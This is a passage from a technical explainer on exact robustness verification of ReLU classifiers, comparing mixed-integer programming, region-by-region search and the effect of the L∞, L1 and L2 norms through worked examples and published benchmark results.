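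Any known adversarial example limits the search, because the closest one can be no farther away. If the known example lies at L∞ distance R, the program can restrict x′ to the box of radius R around the original input and calculate every l and u over that box. The following results all split on h1 first.

| Radius of the box | Bound at the root | Bound with h1 on | Bound with h1 off | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
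| 2 (all valid inputs) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.704 | no solution | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.229 | 0.736 | no solution | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | no solution | 3 |

The last row needs a box exactly as large as ε*, so in practice it is achievable only when an attack has already found the closest adversarial example and the solver only has to prove that it is the closest. But the trend shows why a good attack helps more here than in bisection, where halving the starting interval saves one query. A closer example improves the incumbent and also tightens the constraints on every ReLU.

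If no attack succeeds, one can guess a radius and solve the program within the box of that radius around the original input. If the program has no solution there, ε* is larger than the guess, and the search continues with a bigger box. If it has a solution, the minimum it finds is ε*, because every input outside the box is farther away than every input inside it.

The box is less helpful for L1. An adversarial example at L1 distance 5 gives a box that lets each pixel change by up to 5, which rules nothing out because pixels lie between 0 and 1. Tighter bounds require using the limit on the total change.

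### Tightening bounds only where it helps

MIPVerify calculates l and u layer by layer before the main search. The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which the interval method described earlier also uses. Its bounds are the best possible in the first layer, because the inputs in a box vary independently, but they are often too loose in deeper layers.

In the two-input network with the box of radius 0.8, h1 is at most 1.1 and h2 at most 0.7, so interval arithmetic bounds h1 + h2 by 1.8. Maximising h1 + h2 in a linear program, with each ReLU relaxed to its triangle, gives 1.25. The true maximum, which a full mixed-integer program would find, is 1.1. If the network had a second layer with a ReLU whose input was h1 + h2 − 1.3, interval arithmetic would allow inputs up to 0.5 and leave that ReLU unstable. With the linear program's bound, the input is at most −0.05, so the ReLU is always off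 and needs no yes-or-no variable.

Running two linear programs for every ReLU is slow, and much of that effort would be wasted. Once a ReLU is known to be stable, its output is exactly 0 or exactly t, and sharper bounds can't improve the encoding. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use what they call progressive bounds tightening:

1. Calculate the upper bound by interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or less, the ReLU is always off, so stop.
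2. Calculate the lower bound the same way. If it is 0 or more, the ReLU is always on, so stop.
3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with linear programs.
4. If the ReLU is still unstable, keep the best bounds found and give it a yes-or-no variable.

They apply the same idea to the scores, and stop refining the bounds of a class once it can't win.

A full mixed-integer program can also compute each bound, but this can take exponential time for deep layers. A solver stopped early still gives a valid u, because while maximising t it always has a proved upper limit on t. Tjeng and colleagues correct a 2017 claim by Cheng and colleagues that stopping early makes the calculation useless.

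Tjeng and colleagues removed one feature of MIPVerify at a time and measured the average time per image, in seconds, on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained to resist small changes to its input.

| Feature removed | Calculating bounds | Main search | Nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Interval arithmetic before linear programs | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
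| Bounds restricted to the query's box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

The third row leaves out 3,593 seconds spent once on bounds that the verifier could reuse for every image.

These were decision queries at a fixed L∞ radius of 0.1, not minimisations, which matters most for the third row. Without the box, the main search took about 700 times as long, even though the final program still limited x′ to a radius of 0.1. A minimisation that calculates its bounds over all valid inputs has neither the box nor that limit. The experiment doesn't measure how much of this slowdown a box from an attack would avoid, since such a box is usually larger than a 0.1 box would be for a fragile image and may not be tight.

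In the last row, Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Several earlier verifiers used this simpler version. In the two-input network with the box of radius 0.8, it would lower the root bound from 0.229 to 0 and give the "h1 off" case a bound of 0.533 instead of ruling it out, so the tree would have seven nodes instead of five. In their experiment, the time spent computing bounds also rose more than a thousandfold, presumably because looser constraints in early layers weaken the linear programs for all later layers.

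The network sizes show how much a known radius helps. MIPVerify answered fixed-radius queries on an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, of which only about 1,900 per image were unstable. When Tjeng and colleagues compared minimum distortions with those from other verifiers, they used ordinary digit classifiers with 40 and 60 ReLUs. They also sorted images by minimum distortion for networks with 4,804 ReLUs, but they included only images with an adversarial example within the radius under study, so a box was available for each.

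### Tighter constraints for each ReLU

The relaxation can also be strengthened without better values of l and u. The triangle is the tightest convex region for t and h on their own, but it doesn't account for how t is formed as a weighted sum of several inputs.

The first node of the worked example shows what this costs. At (−0.229, 0.229) the relaxed h1 was 0.55, the same as the triangle allows at (0, 0), because x1 + x2 is 0 at both points. But x2 can't exceed 0.8 in this box, which justifies a further constraint:

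h1 ≤ x1 + 0.8 − 0.5·a1

If a1 = 1, this constraint requires x1 + x2 − 0.5 to be at most x1 + 0.8 − 0.5, which is true. If a1 = 0, it requires 0 to be at most x1 + 0.8, which is also true. The constraint therefore removes no genuine solution. It does exclude the old solution, because it limits h1 to 0.321 when a1 = 0.5 and x1 = −0.229. Adding this constraint and its counterpart for x2 raises the root bound from 0.229 to 0.4.

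A ReLU with n inputs has one such constraint for every subset of them, or 2^n constraints. An equivalent version with n extra variables avoids the exponential list, but it makes every linear program much larger when a ReLU has 784 input pixels. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise that divides each ReLU's inputs into N groups and treats each group's partial sum as a single input. With one group, this is equivalent to the four-inequality encoding, known as the big-M formulation. With one group per input, it is the tightest convex relaxation of that ReLU over a box. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation and adds one variable per ReLU.

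The choice of groups affects how fast the solver runs. Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and split them into equal parts, so that each group holds weights of similar size. When they assigned inputs at random, adding more groups made the solver slower, and with bounds from linear programs, the plain big-M formulation was faster than the badly chosen groups.

One of their tests solves the minimisation problem itself, using L1 distance, on digit classifiers with two hidden layers. The target was the class with the second-highest score, and the solver had an hour per problem. They used linear programs to tighten the bounds for all three formulations. The table gives the number of problems each formulation solved and, in brackets, its average time in seconds on the problems that all three solved.

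| ReLUs per layer | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 (675.0) | 93 (150.9) | 89 (166.6) |
| 75 | 16 (547.3) | 37 (310.5) | 31 (424.0) |
| 100 | 7 (710.8) | 13 (572.9) | 10 (777.9) |

Two groups did best throughout. Four groups give a tighter relaxation, but solving the larger linear programs took more time than the smaller search tree saved. The gain from grouping is large for the smallest network, but doubling the width of the layers still cut the number of problems the best formulation solved from 93 to 13.

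Tsay and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the unbounded input domain, and their other results support this. On the network with 50 ReLUs per layer, the big-M formulation solved 97 of 100 problems that maximised a rival class's lead within an L1 distance of 10, even without the tighter bounds from linear programs. The two tests used different target classes, so the comparison is rough. On the problems that all three formulations solved, the average minimum distance ranged from 2.73 to 6.51, depending on the network. This is more than any single pixel can change, so a simple box around a known adversarial example would have excluded very little.

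### Searching for formulations automatically

Finding a good formulation usually takes an expert, and recent work tries to automate it. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write mixed-integer programs as code, times a solver on each, and asks the language model to combine and modify the fastest. The language model also receives solver statistics, such as the root bound and the number of nodes, to help it identify what is slowing the search. Each new program must reproduce the known optimal values on the test instances, which catches errors like the invalid l above, at least on those instances.

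One of the seven test problems used by Yuan and colleagues is to find the targeted minimum L1 distortion of a small ReLU network. They used their method to develop a program on networks with layer sizes 20, 80 and 10, then tested it on 100 problems with sizes 40, 160 and 20, with a limit of ten minutes each. The standard formulation solved 71 problems in an average (a form of geometric mean) of 69.5 seconds. The new program solved 86, with an average of 21.4 seconds. A rival method that uses a language model only to add constraints to the standard program solved 73.

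The new program represents the change to each input by two variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, which replaces two inequalities per input with a single equation. It also gives each ReLU separate bounds l and u, calculated by interval arithmetic over the full input range, instead of the baseline's single M for both.

MIPVerify already used separate bounds, and Tjeng and colleagues' experiment had shown that removing them slowed solving more than any other change they tested. Yuan and colleagues cite that work as the origin of the problem, but their baseline is the weaker version that it had improved on. So the threefold speedup mostly shows that their method can find a known improvement automatically. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the result with MIPVerify's progressive tightening or with grouped inputs, and their program still allows every input to vary across its whole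 range.

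## Searching outward through the linear regions

Branch and bound starts with the whole search space and splits it into cases. A third exact method starts in the linear region that contains the original input and moves outward one region at a time. It stops once every unvisited region is too far away to contain a closer adversarial example than the closest one found. Jordan and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 as GeoCert.

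Because the scores are linear inside one region, finding the nearest adversarial example there requires solving only one small convex program per rival class, with no relaxation.

### The search

Each ReLU contributes one of the linear inequalities that define a region: its input is at least 0 if it is on, and at most 0 if it is off. Some of these inequalities follow from the others. Each of the rest forms one side of the region, and crossing that side switches one ReLU. (Two ReLUs could switch along exactly the same line, but Jordan and colleagues show that this happens only for exceptional weights.)

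The search keeps a queue of neighbouring regions, ordered by distance from the original input. It also keeps U, the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, which starts at infinity unless an attack has already supplied one.

1. Open the original input's own region.
2. Find the nearest adversarial example in the region just opened, and lower U if it is closer than the current best.
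3. For each side of that region, calculate the distance from the original input to the side. Add the region beyond it to the queue at that distance, unless the search has already opened it.
4. Take the nearest region from the queue. If its distance is U or more, or if the queue is empty, stop and return U. Otherwise open the region and go back to step 2.

On the two-input network in L∞, the search opens three of the four regions.

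| Region opened | Its distance | Nearest adversarial example in it | U | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | none | ∞ | h1 on (0.25), h2 on (0.333) |
| h1 on | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75), at 0.75 | 0.75 | h2 on (0.333), both on (0.833) |
| h2 on | 0.333 | (−1, 0), at 1 | 0.75 | both on (0.833) |

The only region left in the queue begins at 0.833, which is farther than 0.75, so the search stops and returns ε* = 0.75.

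### Why stopping there is correct

Suppose the search stops with some U, but an adversarial example p exists at a smaller distance r. The search can't have opened p's region, because it would have found an example there at distance r or less, making U at most r.

The straight line from the original input to p starts in an opened region and ends in an unopened one, so it must cross from one to the other at some point q. The side it crosses there is in the queue, because step 3 adds every side of every opened region. Since q is on that side and lies between the original input and p, the side's distance is at most r. But the search stopped because everything in the queue was at distance U or more, and r is smaller than U. This is a contradiction, so p doesn't exist.

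If the line passes exactly through a corner where several regions meet, some side touching q still separates an opened region from an unopened one, so the argument holds. It holds for L∞, L1 and L2 because distance grows steadily along a straight line in all three.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound at every step, because no adversarial example is closer than the smaller of U and the smallest distance in the queue. In the run above, the lower bound is 0.25 after the first region and 0.333 after the second, when U is 0.75. After the third, the lower bound equals U.

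The proof also shows that the search must open every region that comes closer than ε*, whether or not the region contains an adversarial example. In L2, where ε* is 1 for this network, the nearest point with both ReLUs on is (−1/3, 0.833), at distance 0.898, so the search must open all four regions.

### Opening fewer regions

A region of a network with n ReLUs can have n sides, and finding the distance to each side takes another convex program. Jordan and colleagues avoid many of these programs by using a known adversarial example at distance U. A ReLU that is stable within distance U can't form a side there, and neither can one whose switching plane is farther away than U. Checking a plane takes only arithmetic, since its L∞ distance is the absolute value of the ReLU's input at the original point divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This gives 0.5/2 = 0.25 for h1 and 0.5/1.5 = 0.333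 for h2.

A Lipschitz constant can also change the order of the queue. The lead is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the Lipschitz constant L is the most the lead can fall per unit of distance. If the lead on a side is g, any adversarial example beyond that side must be at least g/L farther on, so the search can add g/L to the side's distance when ordering the queue.

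For the two-input network in L∞, L is 2, and the lead is 1 throughout the starting region. The queue value of the side towards "h1 on" rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and that of the side towards "h2 on" rises from 0.333 to 0.833. The search opens "h1 on", finds the example at 0.75 and stops without opening "h2 on". It also starts with a lower bound of 0.5 before solving any program. In practice, the search has to use an upper bound on L, and a loose bound loses the advantage. With L = 3.5, which assumes that both ReLUs can push the score in the same direction at once, both sides stay below 0.75 and the search opens three regions again.

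### How GeoCert performed

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. One has two layers of 20 ReLUs, and the other has 70 ReLUs in layers of 10, 50 and 10. They compared GeoCert with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues on 128 images.

| Network | Distance | Average ε* | GeoCert, seconds | Mixed-integer program, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
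| 70 ReLUs | L∞ | 0.191 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 40 ReLUs | L∞ | 0.187 | 4.03 | 0.69 |
| 70 ReLUs | L2 | 1.555 | 4.79 | 4.03 |
| 40 ReLUs | L2 | 1.607 | 21.85 | 5.83 |

The two methods gave the same average distances to three decimals, which is a useful check because they work so differently. GeoCert was slower than the other method in every row, and it was slower on the smaller network than on the larger one, probably because it searched more regions there. In a separate count over 50 images, the search ordered by distance alone opened an average of 25.6 regions for the 40-ReLU network and 5.1 for the 70-ReLU one. Both numbers are far below the trillion activation patterns that 40 ReLUs allow. For versions trained on all ten digits, the averages rose to 90.3 and 17.1, and the Lipschitz ordering cut them to 27.5 and 9.7.

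The case for GeoCert rests more on the lower bounds it returns when it runs out of time. On a network with three layers of 20 ReLUs, neither method could finish in five minutes. For the five images that Jordan and colleagues list, GeoCert's lower bounds ranged from 1.356 to 2.499, against 1.0 or 2.0 for the mixed-integer method. However, they ran the mixed-integer method as a series of decision queries at radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so its bound could only be one of those numbers. A bound of 2.0 means that it ruled out adversarial examples within radius 2 but not within radius 4. Intermediate radii, or a direct minimisation stopped early, might have given a better bound, so the experiment probably overstates GeoCert's advantage.

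### Searching layer by layer

The boundaries where first-layer ReLUs switch are hyperplanes across the whole input space, while those of later layers bend wherever they cross an earlier layer's boundary. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses this structure in an algorithm called LayerCert, which searches outward through the regions formed by the first layer alone and divides a region by the second layer only when that region reaches the front of the queue. The programs for the first layer have fewer inequalities, and LayerCert calculates each region's distance only once, whereas GeoCert may reach the same region through several sides. Lim and colleagues prove that, barring exact ties in distance, each program LayerCert solves can be matched to its own GeoCert program with at least as many constraints.

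A layered search can also discard many regions at once. If interval arithmetic shows that a first-layer region contains no adversarial example within distance U, the search can skip that region and all the regions inside it. LayerCert can also use a linear bound on the lead to rule out part of the input space before the search starts.

Lim and colleagues compared the algorithms on 1-versus-7 networks in L∞. Each run ended when it found ε*, proved that ε* was at least 0.3, or reached the 30-minute limit. The table gives the average number of convex programs per image and, in brackets, the average time in seconds.

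| Hidden layers | GeoCert | LayerCert | LayerCert with both kinds of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 488 (22.9) | 228 (8.6) | 117 (5.8) |
| 3 of 20 | 3,298 (212.3) | 1,618 (62.5) | 613 (22.6) |
| 5 of 20 | 82 (9.5) | 44 (3.4) | 30 (2.1) |
| 2 of 50 | 1,740 (252.8) | 1,620 (111.6) | 378 (24.2) |

The five-layer network was far easier than the three-layer one. As in GeoCert's own tests, the number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how many regions lie near an input.

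### When there are too many regions

The advantage disappears when many small regions surround the input. In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) ran several tools with a two-minute limit per image to determine whether an adversarial example exists within an L2 distance of 0.25. The networks classify all ten digits and were trained to resist attacks. The table shows the number of timeouts among 100 images.

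| Hidden layers | GeoCert | Mixed-integer program | Fast Geometric Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 9 | 33 | 1 |
| 6 of 20 | 42 | 100 | 7 |
| 9 of 20 | 80 | 100 | 37 |
| 3 of 40 | 73 | 100 | 37 |

Within an L∞ radius of 0.01, GeoCert timed out on at most three images per network, presumably because such a small ball intersects few linear regions.

The last column shows Fromherz and colleagues' method, which replaces the convex programs with the plane-distance formula above. A plane is never farther away than the part of it that bounds a region, so the method never skips a region within the query radius, but it may search some beyond it. In the two-input network, the plane x1 = −1/3 is 0.333 away, so a query at radius 0.7 would search the region with both ReLUs on, even though that region is 0.833 away. The nearest point on a decision boundary's plane may also lie outside the region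 being searched, where that boundary doesn't apply. If the network still assigns the original class there, the method can't determine whether the region contains an adversarial example, and returns "unknown". It did so for three to five of the 100 images on each of these networks.

A version that keeps its queue in order of distance gives lower bounds on ε*. After a minute on a network with three layers of 1,000 ReLUs, its bounds averaged 0.083, compared with 0.021 for FastLin, a fast incomplete verifier. Occasionally a true adversarial example reached the front of the queue, making the bound exact, as happened for one of 100 images on that network.

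Training can make the regions larger. Fromherz and colleagues also tested networks trained with a penalty that pushes the decision boundaries and the ReLUs' switching planes away from the training images. Their method had no timeouts on a clothing classifier with 20 layers of 100 ReLUs trained this way, although GeoCert still timed out on half the images.

The running time also depends on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a worst-case bound for verifying a network by listing all its linear regions. The main factor in the bound is the layer width raised to the product of the number of hidden layers and the number of inputs. For one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, that factor is 2,500 with two inputs and about 312 million with five. With 784 pixels as inputs, it far exceeds 2^50, the number of activation patterns, so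 the bound is useless for images.

Recent work on moving between regions has focused on other problems. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same step of switching one ReLU to explore the regions around an input and explain the network's behaviour. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list all of a network's regions to prove that a control system settles into a stable state. They report listing regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools, partly because their parallel processes don't share a queue. An outward search needs that queue to determine when to stop. But given an adversarial example at distance U, one could list all the regions within U in any order and take the smallest adversarial distance found, so faster listing could also help compute ε*.

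### Turning other verifiers into minimisers

Strong and colleagues describe an unordered method of this kind for reachability verifiers, which calculate the exact set of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. These verifiers push the input set through the network layer by layer and split it whenever a ReLU could be either on or off, which gives one convex set of outputs per linear region. To minimise the perturbation, the method takes the adversarial part of each output set, maps it back to the inputs that produce it, and uses a convex program to find the one nearest the original input.

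In the two-input network, score B is always 0 in one of the four regions and ranges from 0 to 3.5, 0 to 2.5 and 0 to 1.75 in the others. The last three ranges reach 1, and mapping the parts that do so back to the inputs gives L∞ distances of 0.75, 1 and 1.5, matching the table of patterns in the first section. This requires the verifier to store which inputs led to which outputs, and some verifiers don't. Without an ordered queue, the verifier also has to process every region in the input set, however distant.

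Verifiers that search by splitting cases need a smaller change. As in the previous section, they keep each adversarial example as an incumbent instead of stopping at the first one.

Strong and colleagues built only this second kind, MarabouOpt, and compared it with MIPVerify and with bisection using the unmodified Marabou. In 200 problems, the task was to find the minimum L∞ distortion for digit classifiers with 100 to 800 ReLUs, with changes limited to 0.05 per pixel. In another 225, the task was to find the smallest change to a single input of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Each problem had a two-hour time limit.

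| Problems solved | MIPVerify | Bisection with Marabou | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (200) | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu (225) | 138 | 123 | 174 |

MarabouOpt did best on the aircraft networks, but on the digits, bisection with the same verifier solved twice as many problems. Strong and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it. Part of the reason may be that MarabouOpt had to start with the full box of radius 0.05, while bisection began at the midpoint, 0.025, where the bounds on each ReLU are tighter. If bisection found an adversarial example there, it never had to consider a larger box.

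## How the L∞, L1 and L2 norms change the problem

A complete verifier encodes the network's weights, ReLUs and scores in the same way for all three norms. Only the few lines of the encoding that measure the distance differ, but they determine what kind of solver the problem needs and how many ReLUs the solver has to split.

### Writing each distance into the program

In the table, r is the radius of the decision query, and δ1, δ2 and so on are extra variables, one for each input.

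| Norm | Limit in a decision query | Minimisation | Extra variables for 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | each input changes by at most r | minimise d, where each input changes by at most d | 0 in a query, 1 in a minimisation |
| L1 | δ1 + … + δ784 ≤ r | minimise δ1 + … + δ784 | 784 |
| L2 | sum of the squared changes ≤ r² | minimise the sum of the squared changes | 0 |

Tjeng and Tedrake (2017) handled all three norms in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, an early version of the work on MIPVerify, formulating the L∞ and L1 problems as MILPs and the L2 problem as an MIQP.

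An L∞ query is the simplest because it only narrows the range of each input. At radius 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.05 can take any value from 0 to 0.15, since valid pixels can't go below 0.

The L1 norm is a sum of absolute values, which aren't linear. The usual solution is to give each input coordinate a variable δ that must be at least the change in that coordinate and at least minus that change. Each δ is then at least the size of the change, and it does no harm if it is larger. In a minimisation, minimising the sum of the δs pushes each one down to the exact size of its change. In a query that limits the sum to r, the true distance is also at most r, and any input within distance r satisfies the constraints when each δ equals the size of its change. These constraints are linear and need no binary variables.

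Carlini and colleagues used a different encoding, because ReLU was the only nonlinear function that their version of Reluplex supported. They wrote the absolute value of a change t as

|t| = ReLU(2t) − t

The identity |t| = 2ReLU(t) − t holds for every t. If t is positive or zero, the right-hand side is 2t − t = t. If t is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the right-hand side is −t = |t|. The identity is a special case of max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, with a = t and b = −t.

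MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so the encoding adds 784 ReLUs to a network that has only 72. Most of the added ReLUs need no case split, because most pixels in a digit image are pure black and can only get brighter, which keeps their ReLUs always on. The others can be unstable, and each one may force the verifier to consider two cases. The extra ReLUs seem avoidable, since Reluplex works on linear constraints and the two inequalities per pixel describe the same ball.

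For L2, the minimisation and decision forms of the problem need different solvers. Minimisation has a quadratic objective with linear constraints, while a decision query has a quadratic constraint, which gives the search space a curved boundary. A purely linear solver can handle neither, because a finite set of linear inequalities can only describe a region with flat sides.

A linear solver can search a flat-sided shape that surrounds the L2 ball. For example, a point within L2 distance r changes each input by at most r, and its absolute changes sum to at most √n·r, where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs, these limits form an octagon around the circle. UNSAT over the octagon proves UNSAT over the circle, but a SAT example may lie up to 8% outside the circle. With 784 inputs, the same limits admit points at L2 distance 5.3r, such as one that changes 28 pixels by r each. The resulting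 lower bounds on ε* are valid but can be very loose.

### Why the closest points look different

Suppose a classifier changes its decision at the line 2·x1 + x2 = 3, and the starting point is (0, 0). The closest point on that line depends on the norm.

| Norm | Closest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, 1) | 1 |
| L1 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| L2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.342 |

The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so once one input has moved by 1, moving the other by 1 adds no distance. At the closest point, every input has therefore moved by the same amount. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so the shortest move changes only the input with the largest weight. L2 lies in between, because the shortest move changes each input in proportion to its weight.

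The two-input network's closest adversarial example is (0.75, 0.75) in L∞ but (−1, 0) in L1 and L2. Splitting a change of 1.5 equally between the two inputs halves the L∞ distance to 0.75 but leaves the L1 distance at 1.5. The point (−1, 0) is at distance 1 in all three norms.

Knowing ε* in one norm gives only a rough idea of ε* in another. For an image with 784 pixels, ε* in L2 is at least ε* in L∞ and at most √784 = 28 times as large. On the networks that Jordan and colleagues used to test GeoCert, the average L2 distance was a little over eight times the average L∞ distance.

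The smallest L1 change that makes the network of Tsay and colleagues classify a handwritten 9 as a 4 alters a few pixels strongly, while the smallest L∞ change alters many pixels slightly. The valid pixel range limits how concentrated an L1 change can be. No pixel can move by more than 1, so an L1 distance of 6.5 requires changes to at least seven pixels. An L1 distance of 5 spread evenly over the whole image would change each pixel by only about 0.006. Some of the closest L1 adversarial examples that Tjeng and Tedrake computed differ from the original in a single pixel, and others in quite a few.

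### Boxes fit only L∞ balls

Interval arithmetic, the quickest way to find the unstable ReLUs, lets each input vary independently within a range. This suits an L∞ ball, which is a box. In an L1 or L2 ball of radius r, any single input can move by r, so the smallest box around the ball also has radius r, but the inputs can't all move that far together.

With 784 inputs, the L∞ ball of radius r is a box whose corners are 28r from the centre in L2 distance and 784r in L1 distance. The L2 ball of the same radius fills about one part in 10^889 of the box's volume, and the L1 ball fills about one part in 10^1930.

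Volume exaggerates the problem, since what matters to the solver is the range of each ReLU's input. That input is a weighted sum, and the most it can change within a ball of radius r has a simple formula for each norm:

- **L∞:** r times the sum of the absolute weights, reached by moving every input by r.
- **L2:** r times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, reached by moving each input in proportion to its weight.
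- **L1:** r times the largest absolute weight, reached by putting the whole change on one input.

As an example, consider a ReLU with 784 weights, some 0.1 and the others −0.1, whose input is −1 when every pixel of the image is 0.5. The radii in the table are roughly the size that exact methods have found for digit classifiers in each norm, and the box is clipped to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1.

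| Ball | Largest rise within the ball | Largest rise within the box around it |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 0.1 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| L2, radius 1.5 | 4.2 | 39.2 |
| L1, radius 5 | 0.5 | 39.2 |

Within the L1 ball, the ReLU's input never rises above −0.5, so the ReLU is always off and needs no binary variable. A solver that used the box instead would allow the ReLU's input to reach 38.2 and treat the ReLU as unstable. The gap between the two ranges is largest when the weights are equal. When a ReLU depends on only one network input, like h2 in the two-input network, the ball and the box give the same range.

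The same formulas show when each ReLU in that network first becomes unstable as the radius grows.

| ReLU | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| h2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

If the L1 and L2 balls were replaced by their bounding boxes, h1's switching radius would be 0.25 in all three norms. Interval arithmetic on the box gives a lower bound on ε* of 0.571 in every norm. Starting from the ranges that the ball itself allows raises the bound to 0.686 in L2 and 0.8 in L1. ε* is 1 in both of those norms.

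Using the L1 ball instead of the box that encloses it can also tighten the bounds when minimising the distortion. Suppose an attack has found the adversarial example (−1.1, 0), at L1 distance 1.1. Over the box of radius 1.1, the input to h1 ranges from −2.7 to 1.7, and the relaxation at the root of the search tree gives a lower bound of 0. Over the L1 ball of the same radius, the input ranges only from −1.6 to 0.6, and the root bound rises to 0.458.

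Tjeng and colleagues found that on the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.1, the number of possibly unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the box's radius passed 0.102. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius 1.5 has an L∞ radius of 1.5, so it contains every valid image.

The formulas apply directly only to the first layer, where the input to each ReLU is a weighted sum of the pixels. FastLin, the incomplete verifier introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, extends them to deeper layers by bounding every unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The input to a deeper ReLU then lies between two weighted sums of the pixels, and the formula for the chosen norm gives the exact range of each sum over the ball.

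A mixed-integer solver can do something similar by including the L1 limit in the linear programs that calculate l and u. Even the tightest version of the grouped encoding of Tsay and colleagues assumes that the inputs to a ReLU fill a box, but it benefits in the same way because the linear programs for the range of each group's partial sum can include the L1 limit. In their L∞ tests, extra constraints during the search didn't seem to help, which they explained by saying that the encoding was already fairly tight over a box.

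### Measured differences in solving time

Tjeng and Tedrake report that their solver performed similarly in all three norms, but they give times only for L1. In their later tests with Xiao, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex in L∞, the only norm for which Reluplex times were available.

Jordan and colleagues' comparison of GeoCert with a mixed-integer method suggests that the problem takes longer to solve in L2 than in L∞. On their two networks, the mixed-integer method took about four and eight times as long in L2, and GeoCert took about four and five times as long. The solves took only seconds, so the ratios might not hold for harder problems.

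The clearest comparison of all three norms comes from incomplete methods. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* timed lower bounds, in seconds per image, on the same digit classifiers, images and randomly chosen target classes. Two of the methods solve relaxed programs like those at each node of an exact search. The "full" version solves them to bound every ReLU as well as the final scores, while the simpler version takes the ReLU bounds from FastLin and solves one program for the final scores. Both bisect over the radius.

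| Hidden layers | Method | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | full programs | 1.93 | 23.1 | 17.3 |
| 3 of 20 | full programs | 7.16 | 66.3 | 82.0 |
| 2 of 1,024 | one program | 20.8 | 195 | 48.1 |
| 3 of 1,024 | one program | 52.7 | 714 | 109 |
| 3 of 1,024 | FastLin | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

L2 was 9 to 14 times slower than L∞ on every network, because its distance limit is a quadratic constraint and the solver can't use plain linear programming. L1 was about ten times slower than L∞ on the small networks but only about twice as slow on the large ones. This is probably because L1 adds 784 variables, which far outnumber the ReLUs in a small network but are a minority of the variables in a large one. FastLin took about the same time in every norm because it applies a formula instead of calling a solver.

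These figures measure the computation needed for one relaxed program, but an exact search also depends on how many it has to solve. Tighter bounds reduce that number, and in these tests the L2 bounds were the tightest. On the network with two layers of 20 ReLUs, the full method's average lower bound in L2 was 77% of the average distance found by the best attack, compared with 40% in L∞ and 41% in L1. With three layers, the figures were 58%, 30% and 33%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the attack distances are upper bounds on ε* and the L1 attack may have been weaker than the others. Still, they suggest that an L2 or L1 relaxation needn't be weaker than an L∞ one if it uses the ball rather than the box around it.

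L1 problems were much harder than L∞ problems for Reluplex. Carlini and colleagues completed only 6 of 90 searches on their undefended network in L1, compared with 38 in L∞. They attributed this to the extra ReLUs and longer bisections in L1. Tjeng and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming to solve the L1 problem on a network of the same size. Every solve finished, though the longest took more than 30,000 seconds. Mixed-integer programming was also much faster than Reluplex in L∞, so the L1 encoding can explain only part of its advantage in L1.

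*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum L1 distortion to within a factor of about ln n on every network with n ReLUs. So even a polynomial-time method that only computes a lower bound must be far off on some networks. The proof covers only L1 and doesn't imply that the other norms are easier.

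### Counting the changed pixels

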